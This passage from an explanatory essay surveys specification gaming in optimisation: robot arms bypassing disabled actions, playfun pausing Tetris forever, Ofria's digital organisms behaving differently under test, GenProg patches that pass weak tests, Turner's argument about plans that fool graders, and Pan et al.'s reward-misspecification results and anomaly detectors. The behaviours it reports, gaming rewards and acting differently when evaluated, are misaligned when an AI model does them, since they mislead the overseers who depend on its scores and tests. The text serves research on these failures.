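The first arm was learning to move a small box around a table. The researchers used the quality-diversity search MAP-Elites to find controllers that left the box in as many different places as possible. With a working gripper, the arm learned to pick the box up. The researchers then disabled the gripper so that no command could open or close it, and expected the arm to do little more than push the box clumsily. The search found a way to hit the box with the gripper at just the right angle to force the fingers open and wedge the box between them. The arm could then carry the box almost anywhere.

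David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to move the second arm, a simulated OSCAR-6, to a target point in mid-air. After they modified the simulator, learning took about five times as long. They watched the arm and discovered that a bug had completely disabled its main motor, which turned the whole arm towards a target. The networks had learned to twist the elbow away from the target and then whip it back, so that the arm's inertia swung it round. Repeating the movement brought the arm all the way to the target.

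Both searches found a way to produce the original outcome with the remaining actions, even though the gripper command still did nothing and the main motor was still dead. A person who wants to prevent an outcome therefore has to know every way of producing it or check for the outcome itself. For example, to keep the box on the table, one could reject any controller that lifts it, whatever the gripper is doing.

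The restrictions did slow learning. OSCAR-6 took five times as long, much as the penalties in the hide-and-seek game delayed the hiders' trick without eliminating it. If the researchers had stopped at the original budget, they might have concluded that an arm without its main motor cannot reach distant targets. Removing an action can shrink the effective search space, but a larger budget can restore what was lost.

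Both results were welcome, or at least harmless. A robot that can still carry things with a damaged gripper is useful, but the same flexibility makes it hard to rely on a missing action as a safeguard. The gripper case also counts against attributing such surprises to maximising a single score, because MAP-Elites was searching for variety.

### Keeping to the trustworthy part of a simulator

Thompson could test 250,000 candidates on a physical chip because each test took five seconds and no configuration could damage the chip. A walking robot would wear out long before completing that many tests. Most researchers therefore evolve robot controllers in simulation and transfer the best ones to a physical robot. The controllers often fail there, and roboticists call this difference between simulated and real performance the reality gap.

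One solution is to build a more accurate simulator, but this takes a lot of work and some errors will always remain. In the 1990s Nick Jakobi, also at Sussex, proposed making simulators crude on purpose. In what he called a minimal simulation, the designer picks out a "base set", his term for the few features of the world that the desired behaviour needs and that the simulator can represent reasonably well. Everything else in the simulator varies at random from one trial to the next.

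The random variation makes the other features useless to controllers. A controller may do well in one trial by exploiting the exact way a simulated wall reflects light, but in the next trial the wall reflects light differently. A controller that scores well consistently must therefore be relying only on the base set. The base-set features also vary slightly, so that controllers learn to tolerate small errors in the model.

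The variation has to be wide enough that an exploit scores less than honest control. Suppose an honest controller scores 7 points in every trial, while an exploit scores 10 if the simulated floor is springy and 0 otherwise. The exploit averages 8 points and wins if the floor is springy in 80% of trials, but it averages 5 and loses if the floor is springy in only 50%. The two tie at 70%. If only the worst trial counted, as in Thompson and Layzell's experiment with four chips, a single trial with a firm floor would make the exploit lose.

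Jakobi tried the method on three quite different robots. A small wheeled robot had to remember which side of a corridor a light had shone from, then turn to that side at a junction. A camera on a gantry had to tell a triangle from a square under very noisy lighting. An eight-legged robot with sixteen motors had to walk around while avoiding obstacles. Accurately simulating those motors pushing against the ground would have been extremely difficult. Jakobi reported that in all three cases, controllers that were reliable in his simulations also worked on the real robots.

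His method resembles an allow-list, since anything outside the base set is unreliable by default. The drawback is that no controller can use a real effect that the designer left out. Evolution in a minimal simulation would not have produced Layzell's radio, and it might also miss a legitimate gait that depends on the springiness of the robot's own legs. An error inside the base set can still cause problems if it is larger than the variation allows for.

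Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux published their transferability approach in 2013. They suspected that performance in simulation often conflicts with performance in reality, because the controllers that score highest in simulation tend to exploit whatever the simulator models badly. They therefore made transferability a separate objective.

During the search, the algorithm occasionally tries a controller on the physical robot and measures how far its behaviour differs from the simulation. From these few trials it builds a model that predicts the difference for controllers it has not tried. It then searches for controllers with both a high simulated score and a small predicted difference. It keeps every controller that no other beats on both, rather than adding the two together, which leaves a range of compromises. These can include a fast gait with a large predicted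 difference and a slower one that should work on the real floor.

Koos and colleagues tested this on navigation with a wheeled robot and walking with a four-legged robot with eight joints. In both cases, about ten experiments on the physical robot were enough to find controllers that performed and transferred well, far fewer than the number of candidates in an evolutionary run. So few were needed because the simulator still evaluates performance, and the model only has to learn roughly which kinds of behaviour the simulator gets wrong.

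The transferability approach narrows the part of the search space where the search is likely to end up, without changing the space itself. It also adds a second proxy, because it uses the predicted difference in place of the actual one. The prediction is based on only ten real trials, so it must be poor for behaviours unlike any the robot has tried. A long search could find controllers that exploit the prediction's errors, so a final test on the robot is still necessary.

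Current work on humanoid robots builds on both ideas. Training now routinely includes random variation of the simulator's friction, masses and delays, which is known as domain randomisation. In 2025 Tairan He, Jiawei Gao and colleagues introduced ASAP, a method that uses the differences between simulation and reality to correct the simulator. They first trained policies in simulation to imitate human movements such as jumps and kicks, then ran them on a physical robot and recorded the results. Next they trained a second network to adjust the simulated robot's actions so that its movements matched the recordings. They trained the policies further in this corrected simulator, and removed the second network before running the policies on the real robot again.

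ASAP followed the intended movements more closely than domain randomisation or conventional calibration of the simulator. But collecting data on the physical robot strained its hardware, and He and colleagues learned real-world corrections only for the ankles, where the mismatch with the simulator was especially large. Training still relied on the original simulator for the other joints.

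## Searches that do not maximise a single score

Researchers have found exploits, or things very like them, in searches that rank several criteria, collect different behaviours, reward novelty or have no stated objective. If maximising a single score causes exploits, such searches should find far fewer of them.

### Ranked criteria

Murphy (2013), in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, describes a pair of programs that play games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s console. (The paper appeared at a joke conference, but the programs are real.)

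The first program, learnfun, uses a recording of someone playing to work out what counts as progress. The console has only 2,048 bytes of working memory, and games usually keep the score, the level and the player's position at fixed places in it. Murphy assumed that winning means increasing some of these numbers.

One number is often not enough to measure progress. Super Mario Bros. stores progress as a world and a level, and the level number falls when the player moves from level 4 of world 1 to level 1 of world 2. Murphy used lexicographic orderings, which compare lists of numbers the way a dictionary compares words, so world 2, level 1 ranks above world 1, level 4. Learnfun looks for lists of memory locations that never go down when compared this way. It builds many such orderings from different slices of the recording and gives more weight to those that rise furthest from beginning to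 end.

The second program, playfun, plays the game using the orderings. It keeps 40 possible futures, which are sequences of button presses up to 800 frames long (about 13 seconds), and tries them in an emulator that can rewind the game. It commits to the ten frames that lead to the best futures according to the weighted orderings, then repeats.

The console's eight buttons allow 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, combinations in every frame. Murphy first had the program try all 256 at each frame and choose the best, and Mario twitched on the spot. He then cut the human recording into ten-frame pieces and built the futures mostly from those, so the human player's habits became the base distribution for the search.

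Playfun still found glitches. In one scene, Mario bounces off a Goomba, a small walking enemy, and is about to hit another one from below, which ought to kill him. But the game treats any contact as a stomp if Mario is moving downwards, even when the enemy is above him. He starts falling just before the contact, so he survives, and the extra bounce carries him to a platform he could not otherwise reach.

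In Bubble Bobble, a game about dinosaurs that trap monsters in bubbles, playfun paused the game when its last life was in danger. It stayed paused for about a thousand frames while it searched possible futures, then resumed and killed three monsters in quick succession.

In Tetris, playfun stacked pieces as fast as it could, possibly because placing a piece earns a few points, and it never completed a line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused and did not resume.

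Murphy thinks that a paused game looks like modest progress because a few memory locations, such as the position in the music, keep advancing. The ranking helps explain why such small changes could matter, since a low-ranked number counts only when every number above it is equal. Pausing keeps the score, level and position unchanged, so the comparison depends on the timers that are still advancing.

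Playfun could press pause only because Murphy had pressed it to get through the menus in his recording. Removing the button would have stopped the pausing but not removed the incentive behind it, and Murphy disliked the idea of a blacklist. During development, the program sometimes settled on pressing no buttons, because waiting also advanced the timers.

### A winner for every kind of behaviour

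To use MAP-Elites, a designer chooses a few ways in which candidates can differ and divides the possibilities into cells. The algorithm copies a stored candidate, changes the copy at random and tests it. It then stores the changed copy in the cell that matches its behaviour if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring candidate.

In 2015 Antoine Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites to prepare a six-legged robot for damage. The search first built a large collection of gaits in simulation, grouped by the share of time that each foot spent on the ground. Dividing that share into five levels per foot, for example, gives 5<sup>6</sup>, or 15,625, cells, and the search looked for the fastest gait in each cell. If a leg later broke, the robot could use the collection to find, in under two minutes, a gait that still worked.

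The team assumed that one cell would stay empty, the one in which no foot ever touches the ground. MAP-Elites filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. (The simulation ignored the first few tenths of a second, so contact during the flip did not count.)

Lehman and colleagues classify elbow-walking as a valid surprise rather than an exploit. That seems right for a project that wanted as many gaits as possible, and a robot with six damaged feet might need to walk this way. But foot contact was a proxy for using the legs, so someone who wanted to know whether the robot could move without its legs would have to reject the result.

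A search for the single fastest gait would have returned elbow-walking only if no other gait was faster. MAP-Elites could keep elbow-walking because no other gait occupied its cell. Searching for variety can therefore turn up odd solutions that a plain maximiser would discard. The same algorithm also found a way to force open a disabled gripper.

### Novelty and curiosity

Novelty search began with an accident on Picbreeder, a website where people evolve pictures by choosing which ones to breed. Kenneth Stanley, one of its creators, was breeding from an alien face when he noticed that the eyes had moved down and looked like wheels. He soon had a picture of a car, which he had not been trying to make. This gave him the idea of selecting for difference alone, which he and Joel Lehman later formalised.

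Video game companies use a related method, curiosity, to look for bugs. Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained 320 agents at once on a map 500 metres square, with lifts, climbable walls and difficult jumps. The game gave them no points. Their only reward was for going somewhere new:

reward = 0.5 × (1 − *N*/500),

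where *N* is the number of recorded visits to a spot, and positions within about five metres count as the same spot. The first visit earns about 0.5, the 250th earns 0.25 and the 500th earns nothing.

The researchers had planted bugs in the map, including places where a player could get stuck and objects with no collision box, the invisible shape that makes an object solid. The agents took about 24 hours to cover 90% of the map. They left the map through a section of wall that had no collision box, and also reached other areas that should have been inaccessible. Agents that also restarted from explored places but moved at random reached only the easy parts of the map.

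Curiosity can lead an agent to a bug without rewarding it indefinitely for staying there. The reward was not defined in terms of escaping, but an agent earns it by going through a hole in a wall because the hole leads to ground that no agent has visited. The reward shrinks with repeated visits, so an agent that hops around the same few platforms, as in the Q\*bert exploit, would eventually earn nothing.

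Sestini, Gisslén and colleagues (2022), in *CCPT*, added human demonstrations to a similar map. Their reward is

*α* × curiosity + (1 − *α*) × imitation + a bonus for being in the goal area,

with a new random value of *α* between 0 and 1 in each episode. At 0 the agent copies the demonstrations as closely as it can, and at 1 it is free to ignore them and look for its own way to the goal. The weight *α* therefore controls how far the search strays from its base distribution.

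After training, the system discards every run with *α* below 0.5 and every run that missed the goal. It then highlights the remaining runs whose routes had the highest average curiosity. These runs achieve the intended result in a way that no demonstrator did, which comes close to the definition of an exploit. Sestini and colleagues report that the method covered more of the map and found more bugs than the methods they compared it with.

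Both teams' results show that a search can find bugs without a game score to maximise. However, the teams designed their searches to find bugs and ran them in maps that contained some, so the results do not indicate how often a search for novelty would find exploits in ordinary engineering.

### Evolution without a stated objective

Some digital-evolution experiments have no fitness function. The organisms are small programs that copy themselves and compete for processor time or storage space. Those that copy themselves faster leave more descendants.

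Charles Ofria used such organisms to study how life copes with high mutation rates. They could speed up their own execution, and so their replication, by performing certain tasks. Ofria wanted to study only their robustness to harmful mutations, so he tried to block every mutation that made an organism replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. The system deleted mutants that replicated faster than their parents and returned the rest to the population.

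Replication rates stayed flat for a while, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they appeared not to replicate in the test but replicated quickly outside it.

He changed the test so that its inputs followed the same random distribution as the normal environment. This helped, but rates still rose because the organisms performed the useful tasks only some of the time. A mutant that performs a task half the time has a 50% chance of looking slow when tested, and if it passes, it can use its advantage from then on. Among ten such mutants, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.5<sup>10</sup>, or 99.9%.

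In the repair that finally worked, Ofria tracked replication rates along each line of descent and, while the organisms ran, removed any that would otherwise have replicated faster than their ancestors. He was now measuring replication rates directly instead of predicting them from a sample of behaviour in a separate test. None of his repairs restricted what the organisms could do.

### Is something still being maximised?

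A defender of the maximisation explanation can reply that all of these searches still maximise something. MAP-Elites maximises speed within each cell. Novelty search maximises difference, and the curious agents maximise a reward that depends on where they have been. Ofria's organisms had no fitness function, but natural selection still favoured the fastest replicators.

Playfun is open to the same objection. A byte holds a number from 0 to 255, so ranking first by world and then by level gives the same order as the single score

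256 × world + level.

World 2, level 1 scores 513 and world 1, level 4 scores 260. Playfun then adds up the weighted results from many such orderings and chooses the highest total.

The objection is correct, but it could make the explanation untestable, since one can describe any search that prefers some candidates to others as maximising something. A better test is a search that stops at the first candidate to pass, because it has no higher score to pursue. The repair program GenProg "fixed" a faulty sorting program by making it always return an empty list, which its tests accepted as sorted. One could still attribute this to GenProg maximising the number of tests passed. That explanation doesn't apply to a search that draws candidates at random until one passes, yet such a search still returns an exploit with probability *e*/(*e* + *c*), the share of exploits among passing candidates.

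The form of the objective still affects which of the available candidates a search returns. In the earlier example with rare, high-scoring glitches, stopping at a low passing mark usually avoided them, while maximising almost always returned one.

The objective also determines how far a search takes an exploit once it has found one. If Sims's toppling creatures had needed to travel only one metre, a tower two metres tall would have been enough. A search for the greatest distance would keep adding height for as long as the search space allowed. Both searches would have produced a useless walker, but in other settings an exploit may do much less harm if the search takes it only as far as necessary.

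### Turner's case against seeking high ratings

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that exploits result from what the search is looking for. He considered AI systems in which one part proposes plans and is designed solely to get high grades from another part. He argued that such a system actively searches for plans that fool the grader. He thought that choosing a simpler goal would not help, and that the argument applied to petting dogs or playing tic-tac-toe as much as to human values.

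Turner illustrates this with two imaginary children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares about working hard, and the other about doing whatever his mother would rate as working hard. At first they behave alike. As the second child becomes cleverer, he learns that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and overrates any plan that involves being near the teacher, so he works a little less and spends more time by the gym. A much cleverer child would find much worse flaws in her judgement. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that could withstand a similarly intelligent proposer of this kind.

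He sees the danger in making a high grade the aim, especially in a search over all possible plans, and does not object to grading plans as such. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun is grading plans, but is not searching for whatever plan would produce the strongest possible impression of fun.

Breadth plays a large role in Turner's argument. He recommends closing off large parts of the space of plans, and he expects the problem to be fairly mild if the system can choose only from a small set of actions. If an action can be three paragraphs of English, he expects a clever system to find seriously harmful ones. He doubts that accepting any plan above a high threshold would help, because many of those plans might also be dangerous. He also asks where the designer of a quantilizer would get a suitable base distribution.

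Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that Turner's alternative has a similar weakness. The mother has to instil the value of hard work somehow, and she might instil something slightly different, such as a love of challenges that leads the child to take ever harder courses and get ever worse grades. Similarly, designers who want an AI to value diamonds might mistakenly reward it for making pictures of diamonds. Shah also argued that considering only two or three plans does not in itself make a system safe, because safety then depends on how the system came up with those plans. He added that a grader can make errors as long as the system it grades cannot exploit them.

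Turner answered that an agent's values can be somewhat wrong without disaster, since the agent is not trying to exploit errors in its own values. But in a search over all possible plans, a single badly overrated plan can cause disaster. Another participant thought that training could go wrong under both designs, but that only the search for high grades also worked against itself.

Turner explicitly excludes cases in which grades only shape a system during training. This leaves out most of the evolved exploits, since a toppling tower does not itself search for high scores. Exploits can therefore arise without the fault he describes. Playfun fits his description much better, because it searches for button presses that score highly on its own objective. Shah's point about where plans come from applies to both kinds of system.

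### Changing the objective in the same game

A direct test of whether the form of the objective matters would give several searches the same space and budget and vary only how they select candidates. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the games company Electronic Arts that comes fairly close to this.

Researchers wanted to find weaknesses in the computer-controlled goalkeeper in the ice hockey game NHL 26 before the game's release. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play a single forward against the goalkeeper. The agent had some of the controls a human player uses, and the researchers limited its reaction speed so that people could copy whatever it found. It received a reward for each goal and smaller rewards for moving the puck towards the net and taking promising shots.

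In the first part of the experiment, 20 runs used this reward unchanged, each with a different random starting point. Nine runs settled on a snapshot from the left of the goal, and the other eleven on a backhand from the right.

The second part used RAID, a method that trains agents one after another. Once an agent has settled on a way to score, later agents get no reward for the same type of shot from within two metres of the same position. In ten runs, RAID found both of the earlier strategies and eight others. Some of its agents scored without shooting, which surprised the researchers.

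When Fuchs and colleagues first showed RAID's results to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found. The experiment used an old version of the game in which those exploits still worked. The 20 ordinary runs produced only two strategies in total, so they must have missed at least four of the six.

Both parts used the same game, controls and learning algorithm, but had different budgets. The ordinary runs took between 16 and 152 minutes each, so all 20 together took between 5 and 51 hours, while the ten RAID runs took 14. A larger budget for the ordinary runs would probably have changed little, since they kept arriving at the same two strategies.

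The experiment shows that the exploits a search finds in a fixed space can depend heavily on its objective, and that a search whose objective requires variety can find more of them. Every RAID agent still maximises a reward, so the experiment does not show what happens when a search stops maximising. RAID also resembles Yudkowsky's story of a programmer who bans one drug after another. Each agent's strategy became off limits to the next, and after nine such bans the search still found a tenth way to beat the goalkeeper.

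## Controlled experiments that enlarge or shrink the space

The hockey experiment changed the reward within a fixed game. Researchers in automatic program repair have done the most thorough experiments of the opposite kind, which keep the objective fixed and change what the search can reach. Their field suits the question because it evaluates candidate fixes with pass/fail tests, and the fix that human developers eventually wrote shows what a correct answer looks like.

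### Patches that pass the tests

A repair system starts with a faulty program and a suite of tests, at least one of which the program fails. It generates small changes to the code, called patches, and runs each patched program on the tests. Researchers call a patch plausible if the patched program passes every test. A plausible patch that is wrong counts as an exploit.

GenProg evolves patches by breeding from the candidates that pass the most tests. One of its patches made a sorting program return an empty list. Also checking that the output contained the same numbers as the input would have caught this.

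In another project that Lehman and colleagues describe, the fitness function limited each program's processor time to prevent runaway computation. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time. In a third case, from other experiments on evolved programs, the score measured how closely a program's output matched target files stored on disk. One candidate deleted the files. The test function then had nothing to compare, so it gave perfect scores to that candidate and all its peers.

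A narrower space would have prevented some of these exploits. For example, removing the ability to delete files would have stopped candidates from deleting the target files. But returning an empty list requires only the ability to return a value, which every sorting program must have, so the tests had to change to prevent that exploit. According to Lehman and colleagues, the researchers either updated the fitness function or banned certain behaviours, and eventually got programs that worked.

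GenProg's exploits were common. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, summarise an earlier audit which found that five of the 110 plausible GenProg patches it examined were correct. Most of the plausible patches simply deleted functionality. Removing a piece of code may be enough to pass the failing test if no other test exercises that code. Kali, a system that only removes functionality, performed at least as well as GenProg.

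Optimizing for a higher score does not seem to explain this. On a subset of the same bugs, GenProg's evolutionary search did no better than random search, and four of the 44 plausible patches from RSRepair, which searches at random, were correct. Better tests made much more difference. With at most two extra tests per bug, GenProg could produce only the five correct patches.

GenProg also shows that a limited search space is not necessarily safe. Its space contains very few correct patches, so most patches that pass the tests are wrong. Two later systems that could make other kinds of changes, SPR and Prophet, produced correct patches for 11 and 15 of 69 bugs, compared with one for GenProg. But they also differ from GenProg in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much the extra kinds of change contributed.

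### Sixteen search spaces for the same bugs

Long and Rinard varied the search spaces of SPR and Prophet. Both systems first rank a program's statements by how suspicious they are. A statement ranks high if failing tests run it, passing tests seldom do, and it runs late in a failing test. The systems then try a fixed set of changes at the highest-ranked statements, such as altering the condition of an "if", adding a guard around a statement, or swapping one variable for another.

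The experiment varied three things:

- The number of statements that the system may change, which was 100, 200, 300 or 2,000.
- The conditions it may write. At first it can only check whether a variable equals a constant or differs from it. The extension adds "less than" and "greater than", and lets it compare two variables.
- The replacements it may make. The extension allows it to replace a variable or constant with a short expression, such as the sum of two variables.

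That gives 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 search spaces for each bug. GenProg's developers had collected the 69 bugs from eight large open-source programs, including the PHP and Python interpreters. For 45 of the bugs, none of the spaces contained a correct patch, so Long and Rinard ran the searches on the remaining 24, with a limit of 12 hours each. The runs and the analysis took over 9,000 hours of processor time.

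A run counts as a success if the first patch to pass every test is correct. This rule doesn't reward a patch for doing more than passing the tests, so maximising a score cannot explain the incorrect patches.

The table shows Prophet's results for the 200-statement baseline, for two spaces that each differ from it by one change, and for the largest space. PHP appears separately because it has 8,471 tests, while the program with the next most has 773 and the compression tool gzip has 12. "Blocked" means a wrong patch passed first although the space contained a correct one. "Timed out" means no patch passed within 12 hours although the space contained a correct one.

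| Bugs and search space | Correct patch in space | Correct patch passed first | Blocked | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other programs: baseline | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Other programs: richer conditions | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Other programs: 2,000 statements | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Other programs: largest space | 11 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| PHP: baseline | 13 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| PHP: richer conditions | 13 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
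| PHP: 2,000 statements | 13 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| PHP: largest space | 13 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Outside PHP, the average space grew from about 46,000 patch templates to 574,000. The number of patches grew even more, because a template can produce many patches and the richer conditions add patches without adding templates. The largest space contained correct patches for 11 bugs, up from 6, but Prophet found a correct patch first for only 2 bugs, down from 5.

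A much smaller space provided most of the extra coverage. With both extensions and 300 statements, the spaces averaged about 82,000 templates and contained correct patches for 10 of the 11 bugs. Making them seven times larger added a correct patch for only one more bug, in the lighttpd web server, at the statement ranked 1,926th.

### Wrong answers and lost time

Blocking is a different problem from timeouts because a blocked search returns a patch that somebody might install, while a search that times out returns nothing. For PHP, adding richer conditions while keeping the number of statements at 200 doubled the blocked patches from 3 to 6 and caused no timeouts. Raising the number of statements to 2,000 caused four timeouts, and blocking fell slightly. In the largest PHP space, Prophet had six fewer successes than at the baseline, and timeouts accounted for five of those six.

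The size of the search space explains the timeouts. The largest PHP space has an average of 356,000 templates, so a system would have to process more than eight per second to finish in 12 hours. In the baseline space, about one every 1.5 seconds would be enough. More computing time should therefore recover some of the losses, but it would not help with the blocked bugs, where a wrong patch has already passed.

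The rise in blocked patches outside PHP, from 1 to 7, overstates the increase in exploits. Prophet already returned wrong patches for four of those bugs at the baseline, but for three of the four the space contained no correct patch to block. The number of wrong patches returned for those bugs rose from 4 to 7. Over all 24 bugs, wrong patches rose from 7 of the 22 returned (32%) to 11 of 17 (65%).

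SPR, which searches the same spaces in a different order, did not show the same increase. It returned 10 wrong patches at the baseline and 9 in the largest space. Outside PHP, two of the first patches it found were correct in each space. It already returned so many wrong patches there at the baseline that a larger space could displace few correct ones.

Narrowing the space below the baseline did not help either. With 100 statements and no extensions, Prophet returned 12 correct patches and 7 wrong ones. With 200 statements, it returned 15 correct and 7 wrong. Widening the space further made the results worse.

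This pattern fits the theory's first-pass ratio, in which the outcome depends on how many exploits and how many intended solutions the extra space contains. For programs other than PHP, Prophet's 12-hour baseline runs found 2,564 plausible patches, of which 7 were correct. Richer conditions alone raised the total to 10,968, of which 6 were correct. For PHP, the baseline runs found 285 plausible patches, of which 18 were correct, and for three of the bugs every plausible patch was correct. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to PHP's much larger test suite.

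### How a learned ranking helps

If Prophet picked at random from those 2,564 plausible patches, it would almost never pick a correct one. It does far better because it first tries the patches it ranks as most likely to be correct. It estimates this likelihood by weighting features of the change and the surrounding code, including what role a variable plays before and after the change. It learns the weights from a collection of correct patches written by people.

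SPR orders candidate patches by hand-written rules. For example, it tries changing existing conditions before inserting new statements. Prophet and SPR have the same search space and the same tests, so the difference between their baseline results (15 correct first patches for Prophet and 11 for SPR) comes only from the order in which they try patches.

Long and Rinard also calculated what would happen if a developer reviewed up to ten plausible patches for each bug and stopped at the first correct one. Outside PHP, in the baseline search space, a developer following Prophet's learned order would find correct patches for 5 bugs after 45 reviews. With the same patches in random order, the developer would find correct patches for about 2 bugs after 76 reviews. For PHP, the order hardly matters (11 bugs with Prophet's order and 10.4 with a random one) because the tests have already removed most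 of the wrong patches.

The ranking works somewhat like a base distribution, keeping every patch in the space but changing which ones the search is likely to reach. Prophet's advantage in wider spaces depended on how they were widened. With 2,000 statements and no extensions, it still found 11 correct patches first, against 7 for SPR. Richer conditions nearly eliminated the lead. With richer conditions and 200 statements, both systems found 11 correct patches first, and in the largest space SPR found 7 and Prophet 6. A ranking that works well for one set of possible changes may need more information when that set grows. Long and Rinard similarly want future systems to use evidence beyond the tests.

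They also suggest smaller spaces aimed at particular kinds of fault, and cite ClearView as a success. ClearView monitors a program during normal runs and infers rules that always hold, such as limits on a variable. When an attack breaks one of these rules, ClearView generates patches that enforce it. In an exercise with ten security holes in the Firefox browser, it closed nine, needing at most three attempts to find a working patch. This goal is narrower than repairing any bug, since the program only has to keep running despite the attack.

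The study covers only two related systems, built by the same researchers, and 24 bugs chosen because at least one of the spaces contained a correct patch. For the other 45 bugs, any patch that passed would have been wrong, so the share of wrong patches must be higher for the whole collection than for these 24.

### Repair with language models

Language models can now write whole patches without a fixed list of permitted changes. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security*, a 2026 survey, warns that this flexibility also enlarges the space of plausible but incorrect repairs. It lists patches that fit the tests too closely, or that suppress a symptom without meeting the intended specification, among the persistent risks. According to the survey, training a model on feedback from tests can help, but the gains depend on the quality of the tests and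 the number of retries allowed.

*PathFix* (2025) proposes a repair method based on the path a program is expected to take. It attributes seven of nine failed patches to overfitting, where a patch satisfies the specification used to check it but does not make the whole program correct. Nine patches are too few to estimate a rate, and the count does not come from a comparison of search spaces of different sizes.

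These findings agree with the older ones about weak tests, but the studies behind them did not widen the search space step by step. A language model is also strongly biased toward code that resembles what people write, which could offset some of the extra breadth, as Prophet's ranking did at the baseline. This bias is not enough by itself, because the models that Stroebl and colleagues tested on short programs still produced many solutions that passed basic tests and failed thorough ones.

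### Finer actions and larger networks

Program repair has a clear line between passing and failing, but in reinforcement learning an agent more commonly maximises a reward that only roughly matches what the designer wants. Pan and colleagues studied this situation by building nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, a response to COVID-19, insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on the proxy rewards and also scored them on the true reward.

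"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" defines optimisation power as the effective search space of policies, which depends on four things the experimenters could vary: the size of the agent's neural network, the length of training, the precision of its actions and the quality of its observations.

The precision test comes closest to changing the action space alone. In the traffic setting, the agent sets the acceleration of some self-driving cars, and its output can be any number. Pan and colleagues kept the network the same size and rounded this output to the nearest multiple of a step *ε*. An output of 0.37 becomes 0.5 with a step of 0.5, and 0.4 with a step of 0.1. Between −1 and 1, the coarse step leaves five possible actions and the fine one leaves 21.

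As the actions became finer, the true reward fell while the proxy reward stayed roughly level. A designer who watched only the proxy would have missed the decline. The result fits poorly with the simplest account of maximisation, in which a search gives up something unmeasured to gain a little more of what it measures, because the agents lost true reward and gained almost no proxy reward. One possible explanation is that many policies earn about the same proxy reward, and finer actions add more bad policies than good ones to that group.

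Better observations had a similar effect. In the COVID setting, the agent tightens, loosens or keeps the current restrictions, and more testing gives it more accurate information about the epidemic. As the testing rate rose, the proxy reward showed no clear trend and the true reward, which also includes political cost, fell slightly.

Pan and colleagues varied the number of network parameters by two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the setting. A larger network can represent more policies, but it may also learn better ones in the same training time, so the experiment does not test breadth alone. The next table gives the results for all nine proxies. A sudden shift means that behaviour changed qualitatively at some network size and the true reward dropped sharply.

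| Setting | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalises health costs too little | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
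| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Measures health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The clearest example of a shift in behavior comes from rewarding average speed when cars on a slip road have to merge onto a busy highway. Self-driving cars controlled by small networks merged and slowed the traffic a little, while those controlled by larger networks stopped on the slip road and never merged.

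Some invented numbers show how a car that never merges can raise the average speed. Suppose 20 cars on the highway travel at 10 metres per second if nobody merges, and all 21 travel at 9 if one more car does. If that car instead stops for good on the slip road, its passenger never gets home, but the average speed is 20 × 10 / 21, or about 9.5, rather than 9.

In the COVID setting, the agent with the larger network tightened restrictions earlier, before hospitals showed much sign of an outbreak. This kept both intensive care use and average restrictions low, but the agent lost true reward because the public would probably resent strict rules with no visible emergency. The shift occurred even though the agent had only three actions available at each step.

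People may disagree about whether a particular drop in true reward is a failure. The diabetes agents with larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency room visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. At those prices, the larger networks' treatment cost more. Some patients would gladly pay more for the lower risk, but a patient short of money might object.

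Four of the nine proxies did not go wrong, so a larger effective search space does not make every flawed proxy disastrous. In Riverraid, for instance, one proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and Pan and colleagues used the ordinary game score as the true reward. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and earned points for passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose.

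Even so, some agents trained on this proxy found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game carried on. These agents collected a high reward for surviving without firing. A proxy can therefore look safe in the overall trend even though individual agents exploit the simulator.

A "no" in the table may also depend on what the experimenters varied. With the other Riverraid proxy, which gave too little weight to smooth movement, the true reward did not fall as networks grew. But when Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer on what appears to be the same proxy, the true reward rose at first and then declined.

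Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over 30 runs of each policy, early and late in training. It was positive in most cases, including cases where the true reward fell, so checking it beforehand would not have revealed the problem. Only the average-speed proxy had a negative correlation.

They also tried to use the results of a narrow search to monitor a wider one. They took an agent with a small or medium-sized network and acceptable behaviour as a trusted reference, then measured how far other agents' choices of action differed from its own. The best detector for the COVID task ranked a bad agent as more suspicious than a good one 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same detector reached only 57% on one of the traffic tasks, and every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. Small networks were thus usable as a fallback,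 but comparing other agents with them did not reliably detect bad behaviour.

### Cutoffs

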